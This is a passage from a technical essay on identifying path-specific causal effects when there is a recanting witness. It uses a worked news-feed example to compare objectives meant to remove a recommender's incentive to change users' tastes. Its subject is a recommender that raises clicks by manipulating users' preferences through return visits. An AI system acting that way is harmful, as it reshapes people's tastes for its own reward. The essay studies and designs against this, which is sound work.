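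In the antibiotics case, we can move the cut only as far as "pneumonia → antibiotics", because pneumonia has other arrows that the researcher wants to keep. Avin and colleagues proved that we can move all the cuts to the action exactly when there is no recanting witness.

When there is a witness, the formula for the effect contains a term that experiments cannot supply. In its simplest form, a witness W affects the outcome Y both directly and through another variable, V. If the arrow from W to Y is cut, the formula is:

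```
P( Y = y )  =  Σ  P( Y(w₀, v) = y ) · P( V(w) = v ) · P( W(a₀) = w₀, W(a) = w )
               over w₀, w and v
```

An experimenter could measure the first two factors because each involves only one hypothetical setting. The third is the joint distribution, or coupling, of one person's responses to two actions, and a trial shows only the separate distribution of each response.

Avin and colleagues proved that this matters by constructing two models with three equally common types of person. In both models, W equals 1 for two thirds of people under the reference action and for one third under the new action. In the first model, W changes for everyone when the action changes. In the second, W is 1 under both actions for one type, 0 under both for another, and changes only for the third.

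They then let the outcome be 1 if W is 1 in either of its two roles or if a coin lands heads. In the first model, W is always 1 in one of the roles, so the outcome is always 1. In the second, a third of people have W = 0 in both roles, and half of those get tails, so the outcome is 0 for one person in six. The two models predict the same results for every experiment but yield different results for the path-specific calculation.

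### A reversed condition in the recommender literature

Farquhar and colleagues cite this result to explain why experiments cannot identify their objective beyond one step, but their printed version reverses the condition. They write that the effect is *not* identifiable if and only if there is *no* node with the paths described above. By that rule, the one-step recommender effect would be unidentifiable, because its graph has no such node. But they exempt one-step effects in the preceding sentence, and they then give the robust state after the first action as an example of "such a node" in the multi-step case.

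The surrounding argument therefore makes sense only with the original condition, and its conclusion is correct. The "no" is evidently a slip, but anyone who uses the printed rule as a checklist will accept the graphs that fail and reject some that pass.

Their version is also slightly looser about the first path, which can be any path from the action to the node. Avin and colleagues require every arrow on that path to be kept. The stricter condition is needed because a variable that the action can reach only through a cut arrow keeps its reference value everywhere, so it never has to take two values.

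### Two steps

Now let the user's return affect their later preferences. This is hard to avoid in practice, because a person who comes back sees more posts, and those posts can change what they like. As in the written specification above, the designer cuts both arrows into preferences:

```
A --> S --> R            kept
A --> Z --> R            cut at A --> Z
A --> S --> Z --> R      cut at S --> Z
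```

S is now a recanting witness. The path from the item to the user's return is kept. From there, one path goes straight to the reward and is kept, while another goes through preferences and is cut. To calculate the reward, we need to know whether the user returned after seeing item a. To calculate the substituted preferences, we need to know whether the same user would have returned after seeing a₀. Written out, the objective is:

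```
E[ objective for a ]  =  Σ  P( S(a) = s, S(a₀) = s₀ ) · E[ R( s, Z(a₀, s₀) ) ]
                         over s and s₀
```

If the noise terms are independent, experiments can supply the second factor. They cannot supply the first, for the same reason as before.

The designer could remove the witness by keeping the arrow from S to Z. The only cut arrow would then start at the action, and the resulting quantity could be identified from the data. But this would also restore the indirect path to changing tastes, which the designer wanted to remove to make the objective safe.

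Longer horizons make identification harder. Over 30 days, each day's return can affect both that day's clicks and the user's tastes on later days. Every return before the last is therefore a recanting witness, and the objective depends on the joint distribution of the same user's entire visit sequences in the two worlds.

The simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used has the same structure. Loyal users appear in the sample more often, and users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. The sample of users therefore affects clicks directly and later clicks through preferences. Farquhar and colleagues could still calculate their objective because whoever writes a simulation decides how its users respond in both worlds.

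### Hidden common causes

The witness criterion guarantees identification only when the noise terms are independent. If a hidden variable affects two variables in the graph, the data may not identify the effect even in one step.

Suppose that a hidden trait, U, affects both preferences and return, as an impressionable temperament might. Compare the ordinary average reward for item a with the path-specific objective:

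```
ordinary:        Σ  P(u) · P( z | a,  u ) · P( s | a, u ) · E[ R | z, s ]
path-specific:   Σ  P(u) · P( z | a₀, u ) · P( s | a, u ) · E[ R | z, s ]
                 over u, z and s
```

A trial can estimate the ordinary average even though U is hidden, because summing over u gives the joint distribution of preferences and return among users who saw a, which the trial records directly. In the path-specific objective, summing over u would give the joint distribution of preferences under a₀ and return under a, which can't be observed in any group of users. A hidden trait can therefore make the path-specific effect impossible to determine even when the total effect can be measured.

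Ilya Shpitser extended the witness criterion to cover such cases, and Steen and Vansteelandt explain the extension. They first group the observed variables into *districts*. Two variables belong to the same district if they share a hidden common cause, or if a chain of hidden common causes connects them. Preferences and return would be in the same district if U affected both, or if one hidden cause affected both preferences and reading speed and another affected both reading speed and return.

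A *recanting district* is a district that two paths to the outcome enter directly from the action, one that the designer keeps and one that the designer cuts. The two paths may enter the district at different variables. If they start with the same arrow, the variable it points to is a recanting witness.

In the one-step graph with a hidden trait, the item affects return through a kept path and preferences through a cut path. Return and preferences are in the same district, which makes it a recanting district, so the objective is not identified.

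Some hidden causes are harmless. Suppose that a user's mood affects both preferences and clicks but has no effect on return. Preferences and clicks now form a district. The item has only one arrow into it, which is the cut arrow to preferences, because the item otherwise affects clicks only through return. No conflict arises, and we can calculate the objective in a different way:

```
E[ R(a, Z(a₀)) ]  =  Σ_s  P( S = s | A = a ) · E[ R | A = a₀, S = s ]
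```

The first factor is the share of users who return, or stay away, after seeing a. The second is the average number of clicks among users who were shown the default item and did the same. Reweighting the default group keeps each user's mood together with that user's preferences, so the experimenter does not need to measure mood. The formula still relies on the cross-world assumption that return under a is unrelated to preferences and mood under a₀. It would also fail if the item directly affected clicks, for example by making the page load slowly, because a second arrow would then enter the district.

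For a designer, the variables a hidden cause connects therefore matter more than the number of hidden causes. In this graph, a hidden common cause of preferences and clicks may be harmless, but a hidden common cause of preferences and return prevents identification. Measuring that cause may let the designer separate preferences from return again.

Shpitser's criterion, combined with a second check, gives a complete test. The criterion is that there is no recanting district. If it holds, the nested counterfactual can be written in terms of the results of ordinary experiments. The second check is whether the available data determine the total effect of the action. Randomising the action is enough to pass it. Old logs may fail it, because whatever led the earlier recommender to choose an item may also affect clicks.

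Both checks are necessary. The do-calculus is the usual set of rules for working out what can be learned about experiments from logs. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, note that its standard form does not apply to complex nested counterfactuals. A developer who used it alone could establish that the logs identify the effect of showing an item, but not whether they identify the part of that effect that bypasses preferences.

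### A running example

A small example with numbers shows how much a single witness can matter. A news feed can promote a new topic to a user, which is the candidate action (A = 1), or show its usual selection, which is the default (A = 0). S is 1 if the user returns during the following week. Z is 1 if the user likes the topic at the end of that week. The reward is S × Z, so the system earns one click from a user who has returned and likes the topic, and nothing from anyone else. As in the two-step graph, S can affect Z. A trial with unlimited users gives these figures:

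| | Default (A = 0) | Candidate (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Users who like the topic, among those who return | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Users who like the topic, among those who stay away | 0.2 | not needed |

The missing figure isn't needed because a user who stays away after seeing the candidate earns the system nothing. The noise terms of S and Z are independent, so S and Z have no hidden common causes.

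The default's ordinary reward is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 clicks per user, and the candidate's is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The total effect of the candidate is therefore +0.22, so a recommender trained on clicks would choose it.

The path-specific objective counts a click if the user would return under the candidate and would like the topic under the default. Whether the user would like the topic under the default depends on whether they would have returned under the default. Let p be the share of all users who would return in both worlds. Of the 0.6 who return under the candidate, p would also have returned under the default, and 80% of them would like the topic. The remaining 0.6 − p would have stayed away under the default, and only 20% of them would like it:

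```
objective for the candidate  =  0.8 · p  +  0.2 · (0.6 − p)
                             =  0.12 + 0.6 · p
```

The trial does not identify p, which cannot exceed 0.4 because only 40% of users return under the default. It can be zero, because 40% and 60% of a population need not overlap. The objective for the candidate therefore lies between 0.12 and 0.36. The objective for the default is its ordinary reward of 0.32, since both worlds are then the same. The path-specific effect is the difference between the two objectives, so it lies between −0.20 and +0.04.

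So the data do not determine even the sign of the effect. A system trained on this objective should promote the topic if p is above one third, but not if p is below it.

Two populations show that both ends of the range are possible. In each, e_S is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 for each user, and it determines whether the user returns:

```
                     returns under the default if     returns under the candidate if
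Steady population:   e_S is below 0.4                 e_S is below 0.6
Swapped population:  e_S is below 0.4                 e_S is 0.4 or more
```

In the steady population, promoting the topic keeps everyone who would have returned anyway and attracts some others. In the swapped population, it drives all of those users away and attracts everyone else. The users divide as follows:

| | Steady population | Swapped population |
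|---|---|---|
| Return under both actions (p) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Return only under the candidate | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Return only under the default | 0 | 0.4 |
| Return under neither | 0.4 | 0 |
| Objective for the candidate | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Path-specific effect | +0.04 | −0.20 |

Preferences work the same way in both populations. A second number, e_Z, drawn independently of e_S, determines whether a user likes the topic for each combination of action and return.

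An experimenter would get the same results in both populations. Showing everyone the default brings back 40% of users, of whom 80% like the topic. Showing everyone the candidate brings back 60%, of whom 90% like it. The experimenter could also control the visits, perhaps by paying every user to return. After seeing the default, 80% of all users would then like the topic. If the experimenter blocked everyone's access for the week, 20% would. Even if the experimenter could set each user's preferences directly, return rates and rewards would still be the same in both populations.

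The results agree because the outcome of any experiment depends on each user's return under only one of the two actions, while the path-specific objective depends on both.

Independent noise does not help here, although it was enough in the one-step case. It guarantees that e_S carries no information about e_Z, but e_S alone determines a user's return in both worlds, and the two populations differ only in how it does so. A designer may reasonably want to rule out the swapped population because few changes to a feed would drive away every regular visitor, but that judgement about people does not come from the trial.

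## Assumptions and substitute quantities that restore identification

In the news-feed example, p, the share of users who would return under both feeds, remained unknown. A designer who needs a single value for the path-specific objective can either assume something about p or replace the objective with a similar quantity that does not depend on it. Medical statisticians developed most of the available options because they often face the same problem. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) observes that recanting witnesses are common in epidemiology, particularly when the mediator (the variable on the path of interest) occurs long after treatment begins. A feed judged over thirty days has a similar delay between treatment and mediator.

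In the example, the effect ranges from −0.056 to +0.16 depending on the option, so the choice of option can change whether the system should promote the topic. Some options also leave the system with a control incentive over preferences, and others do not.

### Assuming something about who returns

Monotonicity is the assumption that nobody who would return under the default would stay away under the candidate. Everyone who returns under the default then returns under both, which determines p:

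```
monotonicity:    S(1) ≥ S(0) for every user
p             =  P( S(0) = 1 )       =  0.4
objective     =  0.12 + 0.6 · 0.4    =  0.36
effect        =  0.36 − 0.32         =  +0.04
```

Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele proved in 2014 that an assumption of this kind identifies the effect when the witness is a single yes-or-no variable and the noise terms are independent. The objective is unchanged, with both arrows into preferences still cut, so the system has no control incentive over preferences.

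A trial can refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. If people who mainly read sport return less often under the candidate, the candidate must have driven some of them away. If every such group returns at least as often, the candidate may still have driven away some users in each group while bringing back at least as many others. Some loss is likely on a real feed, because a promoted topic displaces posts that some users came for. In the example, the effect falls to zero if the promotion drives away one user in fifteen.

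Monotonicity also helps less when the witness has more than two values. Let S be the number of visits. Suppose that under the default half of users make no visits and half make one, and that under the candidate half make one and half make two. Monotonicity holds automatically because no user can make fewer visits under the candidate, but we still can't tell whether the users who make two visits would have made one or none under the default. A designer would need a stronger assumption, for example that users keep their rank order from one feed to the other. With thousands of candidate items, the designer also has to defend monotonicity for each item, and reverse its direction for any item that lowers the return rate.

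A different assumption is that a user's return under one feed is unrelated to the same user's return under the other:

```
response independence:   S(1) is independent of S(0)
p             =  0.4 · 0.6           =  0.24
objective     =  0.12 + 0.6 · 0.24   =  0.264
effect        =  0.264 − 0.32        =  −0.056
```

This assumption concerns one variable in two worlds, so it does not follow from independent noise terms. It also describes people poorly, since someone with a long commute and a habit of reading the news is likely to come back under either feed. A designer can easily adopt it by accident by using a simulator that draws new random numbers for each pass through the equations.

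The independence assumption is more believable within groups of similar users. Suppose half the users are regulars, who return with probability 0.7 under the default and 0.9 under the candidate, and half are occasional visitors, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. The overall return rates are still 0.4 and 0.6. If the two responses are independent within each group, p is 0.33, the objective is 0.318 and the effect is −0.002. An analyst with good records of past visits therefore has to assume independence only for the variation those records don't explain.

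A wrong assumption about p makes the reward inaccurate, so the system may promote things it should not, but the error does not create an incentive to change anyone's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about their own approximations, which may be inaccurate but do not create a directed path from the action to the substituted preferences.

### Cutting only the arrow from the feed to preferences

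As the last section noted, keeping the arrow from S to Z removes the recanting witness. With only the arrow from A to Z cut, the calculation needs the user's return under the candidate alone:

```
E[ R( S(1), Z(0, S(1)) ) ]
   =  Σ  P( S = s | A = 1 ) · P( Z = z | A = 0, S = s ) · E[ R | s, z ]
      over s and z
   =  0.6 · 0.8   =  0.48

effect  =  0.48 − 0.32  =  +0.16
```

This quantity still combines a return under one feed with preferences formed under another, so identifying it requires independent noise terms. Under that assumption, trial data are sufficient. It leaves out 0.54 − 0.48 = 0.06 of the total effect, which is the gain from changing tastes directly. Steen and Vansteelandt report that effects of this kind, which run through a mediator but not through an earlier witness, are called "partial" or "semi-natural" indirect effects.

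The drawback is that the indirect path to changing tastes stays open. In the example, the new value is higher than the objective with both arrows cut, and the difference is 0.6 · (0.6 − p), which is at least 0.12. In the steady population from the last section, where promotion drives nobody away, 20% of users return only because of the promotion. Under the default, they would have stayed away and one in five of them would have liked the topic. Cutting only one arrow assigns them the tastes of people who returned, four in five of whom like it. This contributes 0.12 of the +0.16, so three quarters of the apparent benefit is a reward for getting people interested by bringing them back.

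A designer might accept this, arguing that it is fair for people to acquire tastes by using a site they chose to visit. That position is reasonable for a cookery site but harder to defend for a feed that sends a reminder every evening and is full of one party's news.

### Drawing preferences at random

Instead of asking what this user would have liked under the default, we can give the user preferences drawn at random from everyone's preferences under the default. Effects defined this way are called randomised interventional effects. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, traces the idea to work by Robins in 2003 and its popularity to a 2014 paper by VanderWeele and colleagues. Let G be the random draw. In practice it comes from users with the same recorded characteristics, but the example has none, so it comes from the whole population:

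```
P( G = 1 )  =  P( Z(0) = 1 )   =  0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.2  =  0.44

candidate:     E[ R( S(1), G ) ]  =  0.6 · 0.44  =  0.264
default:       E[ R( S(0), G ) ]  =  0.4 · 0.44  =  0.176
effect                                           =  +0.088
```

The draw does not depend on whether the user returns in either world, so p drops out and the calculation needs no cross-world assumption. The system cannot affect the distribution G is drawn from, so it has no control incentive over preferences.

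The candidate's value is 0.264 both here and under response independence, but the effect is +0.088 here and was −0.056 there. The candidate's values match because, under response independence, a user's return under the candidate is independent of their preferences under the default. So 44% of those who return would like the topic, the same share as in the whole population. A random draw gives the same 44% by construction.

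The two effects differ only in the value of the default. Response independence cannot apply to two copies of the same action, because the user's response is the same in both. The default therefore keeps its ordinary reward of 0.32, which is high because most users who return like the topic. In the randomised version, the default's users also receive shuffled preferences. This breaks the link between returning and liking the topic, and lowers the default's value to 0.176. The two effects therefore differ by 0.144.

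Miles describes how randomised direct and indirect effects add up to a total effect in which even the reference group has shuffled mediators. This total generally differs from the ordinary total effect. In the example, the path-specific effect lies between −0.20 and +0.04 in every population that fits the trial. The randomised effect falls outside that range, so it can't serve as an estimate of the path-specific effect.

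Designers may nonetheless compute this randomised quantity without intending to. Farquhar and colleagues define their objective with a nested counterfactual, but their practical formula for the policy baseline samples preferences from a distribution given the user's current state. If the sampler draws new random numbers for each user, the sampled preferences are a random draw from those of users in that state. If the designer scores the default in the same way, promoting the topic scores 0.264 and the default scores 0.176, so the system promotes the topic. If the designer instead compared 0.264 with the default's actual reward, the system would not promote it.

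The random draw also changes which users the system benefits from bringing back. Under the original objective, a returning user adds a click only if they would have liked the topic anyway. Under a random draw, returning users count the same whether or not they would have liked it. Drawing from users with similar histories reduces this problem, but only as far as the histories predict individual tastes.

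### Miles's objection to randomised effects

Miles sets out criteria that a quantity should meet to be called an "indirect effect". One, the sharp null criterion, is that it should be zero if no individual has an indirect effect. Another is that if the individual effects all have the same sign, the overall effect should not have the opposite sign. Nested counterfactuals meet both criteria. Miles proved that randomised indirect effects meet neither when there is a recanting witness, even if the noise terms are independent.

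Miles's counterexample depends on two groups that do not overlap. Suppose an item changes the preferences of half the users, but these users click the same amount whatever they prefer. The other half click according to their preferences, but the item does not change those preferences. So nobody clicks more because the item changed their preferences. But the random draw gives the second group preferences from the whole population, including the changed preferences of the first group. The share of users assigned the new preference rises by one half, and half of all users act on it, so the randomised indirect effect is one quarter. He shows that the effect can come arbitrarily close to one quarter in either direction.

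VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such a case in 2017 and argued that it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", since the two groups must not overlap at all. Miles answers that ruling it out is a further assumption. If we assume some overlap, the randomised effect reliably detects whether an indirect effect exists, but its sign can still be wrong, even when every affected individual is affected in the same direction. Detection may be enough for an epidemiologist who only wants to know whether a mechanism exists, but it is of little use to a recommender's designer, whose training objective depends on the sign.

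Miles also gives conditions under which the problem disappears, such as when the mediator's average effect on the outcome does not depend on the treatment, or when it does not depend on the witness. Both conditions fail in the news-feed example. Users click only if they return and like the topic, so liking the topic has no effect on clicks unless the user returns.

A better defence, which Miles accepts, is that a randomised effect does have a causal meaning, because it compares two interventions that first assign the item and then assign preferences by lottery. It is also an average of simpler effects. If everyone liked the topic, the candidate would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 more clicks per user than the default, and if nobody did, the two would earn the same. The draw makes 44% of users like the topic, so the randomised effect is 0.44 · 0.2 = 0.088 clicks per user. This effect has a clear meaning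 for a population with shuffled tastes, but that does not settle whether a designer should train a system on it.

Miles's proof concerns the indirect effect, which a path-specific objective discards. A small change to the example shows a similar weakness in the part the objective keeps. Suppose that users who stay away under the default never like the topic, so that 0.2 becomes 0, and that promotion drives nobody away. Every user whom the promotion brings back then has baseline preferences that produce no clicks, so the path-specific effect is zero for each user. But the randomised effect is 0.2 · 0.32 = +0.064, because the random draw assigns some of these users another user's interest in the topic. A system trained on the randomised effect would promote the topic even though no user with their own baseline preferences would click more as a result.

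### Recanting twins

Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, set out to build path-specific quantities that can be identified from trial data and that pass a sharp null test. He starts from audit studies, in which researchers send employers CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This changes what the employer learns about the applicant without changing the applicant. Díaz applies the same idea to the arrows of a causal graph. A variable keeps its value, but some of the variables it affects receive a random draw in its place.

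This leads to the recanting twin. A recanting witness has to take two values at once, so we keep the person's own value in one role and give the other role to a stand-in, the twin, whose value is drawn at random from the witness's distribution under the relevant action. For the path from the feed through return to clicks, let T(0) be a random draw from returns under the default:

```
candidate:   E[ R( S(1), Z(0, T(0)) ) ]   =  0.6 · 0.44  =  0.264
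default:     E[ R( S(0), Z(0, T(0)) ) ]   =  0.4 · 0.44  =  0.176
effect                                                   =  +0.088
```

The user's own return determines whether a click is possible, and the twin's return affects the preferences. On this path the result equals the randomised effect, because preferences that depend on a stranger's return are as unrelated to the user's own return as preferences drawn at random. The system again has no control incentive over preferences.

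The method also gives each of the other paths its own effect, and adds a term for intermediate confounding, meaning the influence of the witness on both the mediator and the outcome:

| Path | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feed → return → clicks | 0.264 − 0.176 | 0.088 |
| Feed → return → preferences → clicks | 0.336 − 0.264 | 0.072 |
| Feed → preferences → clicks | 0.54 − 0.48 | 0.060 |
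| Intermediate confounding | 0.144 − 0.144 | 0 |
| Total effect | 0.54 − 0.32 | 0.220 |

Díaz proved that these path effects are zero when no mechanism operates along the path. This is consistent with the altered example above, where the twin effect would also be +0.064. Although the users in that example don't like the topic under the default, the path from return to clicks still operates for them, because they would click after returning if they did like it. The guarantee is useful for deciding whether a mechanism exists. However, Díaz calls his measures descriptive rather than prescriptive because they do not identify which actions would lead to different outcomes, which a training objective has to do.

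Twin effects might still be good enough in practice if they usually agreed with effects based on nested counterfactuals, which statisticians call natural effects. In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) proved that the two kinds of effect are identical when the outcome is linear in the witness and the mediator, with no interaction between them. The effects can also be identical with an interaction if every equation is linear and the treatment changes the witness by the same amount for everyone with the same background characteristics. Neither result helps with the news feed, where the reward S × Z consists entirely of an interaction and the promotion affects some users and not others.

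Le and colleagues then simulated cases where the effect along a path could be positive for some people and negative for others. They varied four features of the simulated populations, including the correlation between a person's two values of the witness, and calculated both kinds of effect from ten million simulated people in each setting. According to their abstract, the two effects differed in sign in 5% to 43% of settings and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%, though the results section gives a slightly higher ranking figure, 59.7%, for one scenario. For the path that corresponds to feed → return → clicks, the signs differed in 8.1% to 27.5% of settings across the four scenarios reported in the main text.

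These percentages can't be used to predict how often a real analysis would go wrong, because Le and colleagues chose the parameter values without a particular application in mind. Some sign disagreements also involved effects close to zero. In the scenario with a yes-or-no witness and outcome, the two effects typically differed by less than 0.05 when their signs disagreed.

Rankings disagreed more often as the correlation between a person's two witness values became more negative, and signs disagreed less often as it became more positive. No trial can measure this correlation, which is the same missing information as p. In the news-feed example, the twin effect has the right sign only if the correlation between a user's two returns is above about 0.39, or equivalently, only if p exceeds one third.

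Le and colleagues found that the intermediate confounding term, which seems a natural way to detect disagreements from the data, did not predict them in either sign or ranking. In the example, the term is zero only because the return rates of 40% and 60% are equally far from one half, yet the twin effect differs from the path-specific effect by at least 0.048 in every population that fits the trial.

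Le and colleagues also propose a check that adds up the effects along the two paths through return, because this sum can be identified from data for both kinds of effect. If the sums differ, the two kinds of effect must disagree on at least one path. Both sums are 0.16 in the example, so this check detects no problem either.

The twin effect and the path-specific effect must have the same sign if the effect along the path has the same direction for everyone. Le and colleagues call this monotonicity too, but it concerns the direction of effects along a path. It holds for return in the steady population, where the path-specific effect is +0.04 and the twin effect is +0.088. But someone willing to assume that promotion drives nobody away could calculate the path-specific effect directly, without the twin.

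*General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) extends the method by defining twins for policies that adjust each person's current treatment, which could describe a feed that shows everyone slightly more local news than they see now. All of these methods require data on the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) points out that existing methods fail if any part of the witness is hidden, and it uses proxies, which are observed variables related to the hidden ones.

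Gong and Zhu (2021) made a related proposal earlier, in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*. "Information" in the title refers to a philosophical view of causes as transfers of information, not to information theory. The action's new value travels only along the chosen path, and the variables on that path respond with a new, independent copy of their noise. This new noise makes the effect identifiable despite a recanting witness. If the real world is the default feed and the path runs through return to clicks, their formula gives 0.264 for the candidate and 0.176 for the default. This is again the randomised effect, with the same drawback for a designer who wants to know about the original user.

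### Splitting the action into parts

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) avoids nested counterfactuals. It assumes that a treatment consists of several components that someone could alter separately, each acting through its own path. The effects of these components are called separable effects.

Robins and colleagues' running example is an imaginary trial of a drug for river blindness. Researchers assign the drug at random and also give participants access to a clinic that treats side effects. People outside the trial decide for themselves whether to take the drug and have no clinic. The part of the trial's effect that doesn't run through the drug is the effect of giving people access to the clinic while leaving their choices about the drug as they are outside the trial. Researchers could arrange this in reality, but Robins and colleagues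 add that people would have to choose before hearing about the clinic, since knowing about it might affect their choice.

For the news feed, suppose that promoting a topic involves a notification that there is something new to read, and the posts themselves. If the notification affects only whether people return, and the posts have no effect on return but directly affect tastes, an experimenter can send the notification and show the usual posts:

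```
E[ R( notification on, usual posts ) ]  =  0.6 · 0.8   =  0.48
effect                                  =  0.48 − 0.32 =  +0.16
```

This is the same value as for the single cut because, in both cases, users in the experiment come back and what they see then changes their tastes. Robins and colleagues proved that their approach is closely tied to nested counterfactuals unless there is a recanting witness. Return is a recanting witness here, so the experiment cannot provide the objective with both arrows cut, and the system can still gain by changing tastes through return visits.

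The experiment does remove the reliance on a cross-world assumption. The designer instead claims that each component acts only through its own path, which a trial that varies the components separately can test. This claim will often be false for a recommender, because the posts that bring people back also change what they like. A headline, for example, cannot easily be divided into a part that attracts and a part that persuades. The claim is more believable for notifications, page speed or the time of day new posts appear.

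If the components really can be separated, a designer could go beyond measuring their effects and let the trained system control only the notifications and the timing, while the default policy chose the posts. This would keep the system from directly influencing the real user's tastes. None of the other options does this, because they change only the score. However, the system could no longer learn which posts suit which user.

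### Stopping after one step

Return becomes a witness only because the reward counts clicks made after a visit has had time to change the user's preferences. A designer could avoid this by rewarding the system only for the first click on a return visit, before the user has read anything. The visit cannot have affected the preferences behind that click, so the arrow from S to Z disappears from the graph. If the noise terms are independent, a trial then identifies the result by the one-step formula from the last section.

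The figures in the running example can't provide a value for this option because they record interest at the end of the week. The trial would have to measure interest when users return, and at a comparable time for users who stay away.

Several earlier proposals stayed within this limit. Farquhar and colleagues mention Taylor's 2016 proposal for ignoring effects through a chosen channel, which mostly considers one-step decisions. They also mention medical work that used a single time step to choose treatments by their path-specific effects.

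A one-step objective with the arrow from A to Z cut leaves no control incentive over preferences within the step. Training as a whole can still create one, as Krueger and colleagues' experiment with population-based training showed. A one-step objective also ignores benefits that take longer to appear, such as a user's growing trust in the site, and it does not remove confounding by a hidden trait that affects both interest and return.

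### The options compared

Only monotonicity and response independence keep the objective that the designer originally specified. Monotonicity is usually the more realistic of the two, provided that no group of users returns less often under the candidate. The randomised draw and the recanting twin remove the incentive but replace the objective with a different quantity. The single cut and the split action also change the objective, and they leave part of the incentive in place.

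| Option | What the designer assumes or changes | Candidate | Default | Effect | Control incentive over preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary click reward | Nothing | 0.54 | 0.32 | +0.22 | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Promotion drives nobody away | 0.36 | 0.32 | +0.04 | No |
| Response independence | Return under one feed is unrelated to return under the other | 0.264 | 0.32 | −0.056 | No |
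| Single cut | Changes of taste caused by return visits count | 0.48 | 0.32 | +0.16 | Yes, through return |
| Randomised draw | Users receive baseline preferences by lottery | 0.264 | 0.176 | +0.088 | No |
| Recanting twin | A stranger's return shapes the user's preferences | 0.264 | 0.176 | +0.088 | No |
| Separable components | Notification and posts each act through their own path | 0.48 | 0.32 | +0.16 | Yes, through return |
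| One-step horizon | Only the first click on return counts | Needs new data | Needs new data | Needs new data | None within the step |

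## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when no further assumption is accepted

A designer may want to keep the original objective without assuming anything about p, the share of users who would return under both feeds. The trial then can't supply a single value for the objective, but it can rule out many. Partial identification means reporting every value compatible with the data and the accepted assumptions. When these values form a range, its two ends are called bounds. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, call bounds valid if no value outside them is possible given the true probabilities, and sharp if the bounds are attainable. Valid bounds that are not sharp are safe to use but may be wider than necessary. Farquhar and colleagues mention that milder assumptions could sometimes bound a path-specific effect, but they did not derive any bounds.

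### Limits on p from the return rates

In the news-feed example, 40% of users return under the default and 60% return under the candidate. The overlap between these two groups can't be larger than the smaller group. If the two percentages added up to more than 100%, the groups would also have to overlap by at least the excess. This gives two limits:

```
max( 0, 0.4 + 0.6 − 1 )  ≤  p  ≤  min( 0.4, 0.6 )
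                      0  ≤  p  ≤  0.4
```

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, which apply to any two events whose separate probabilities we know. With independent noise terms, they give the range found earlier, an effect between −0.20 and +0.04. These bounds are sharp because the swapped and steady populations reach the two ends.

A range like this sometimes determines the sign of the effect. If the candidate brought back 90% of users instead of 60%, at least 30% of users would have to return under both feeds. The effect would then lie between +0.04 and +0.10, and the designer could promote the topic without assuming anything about who returns. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) similarly notes that bounds on natural direct effects can exclude zero even when the only assumption is that treatment was random.

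### Dropping independent noise terms

The calculation so far uses the liking rates of 0.8 and 0.2 for users selected by their return under the *candidate*, which is valid only if the noise terms are independent. A hidden trait such as curiosity might violate this by making some people both likely to respond to a promotion and likely to enjoy the topic anyway. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the size of a path-specific effect depends partly on whether the people whose mediator responds strongly to treatment are also those whose outcome responds strongly to the mediator.

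Without independence, the designer can still use two facts from the trial. Under the candidate, 60% of users return. Under the default, 44% of users like the topic. A user counts towards the objective only by belonging to both groups, so the same limits apply to their overlap:

```
max( 0, 0.6 + 0.44 − 1 )  ≤  objective  ≤  min( 0.6, 0.44 )
                    0.04  ≤  objective  ≤  0.44
                   −0.28  ≤   effect    ≤  +0.12
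```

At the upper end, the promotion brings back everyone who would like the topic under the default. At the lower end, it brings back all 56% who would not like it, and only 4% who would. Both cases fit the trial, so these bounds are sharp too.

Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2017), in *On Partial Identification of the Natural Indirect Effect*, trace this kind of calculation to Robins and Richardson, who in 2010 bounded direct and indirect effects without assuming cross-world independence. In 2014, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Phiri extended the bounds to graphs with a recanting witness, and their formula gives bounds of 0.04 and 0.44 here. Breum and colleagues show that the 2010 bounds are valid but not necessarily sharp.

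Redefining the effect in terms of separable components does not necessarily narrow its bounds. Breum and colleagues studied a treatment whose components always occur together in the data, where the mediator and the outcome have hidden common causes. They found that the sharp bounds on separable effects were the same as the existing bounds on natural effects. To learn more, a designer would have to run a trial that varies the components separately.

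Suppose we assume monotonicity, meaning that the promotion drives nobody away, but not independent noise. The candidate then keeps all the users who produce the default's 0.32 clicks and adds another 20% of users. Between 0% and 60% of these extra users could like the topic under the default, so the effect lies between 0 and +0.12. A designer who only wants to rule out a negative effect therefore needs monotonicity but not independence.

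| Assumptions added to the trial | Objective for the candidate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 to 0.44 | −0.28 to +0.12 |
| Independent noise terms | 0.12 to 0.36 | −0.20 to +0.04 |
| Monotonicity | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0 to +0.12 |
| Both | 0.36 | +0.04 |

A designer could also allow for a hidden common cause but assume a limit on its strength. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) concerns this kind of analysis.

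### The break-even point

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion changes. With independent noise terms, the candidate beats the default only if p exceeds one third. Since 40% of users return under the default, more than about 83% of them would also have to return under the candidate, so the promotion must drive away fewer than one in six of them.

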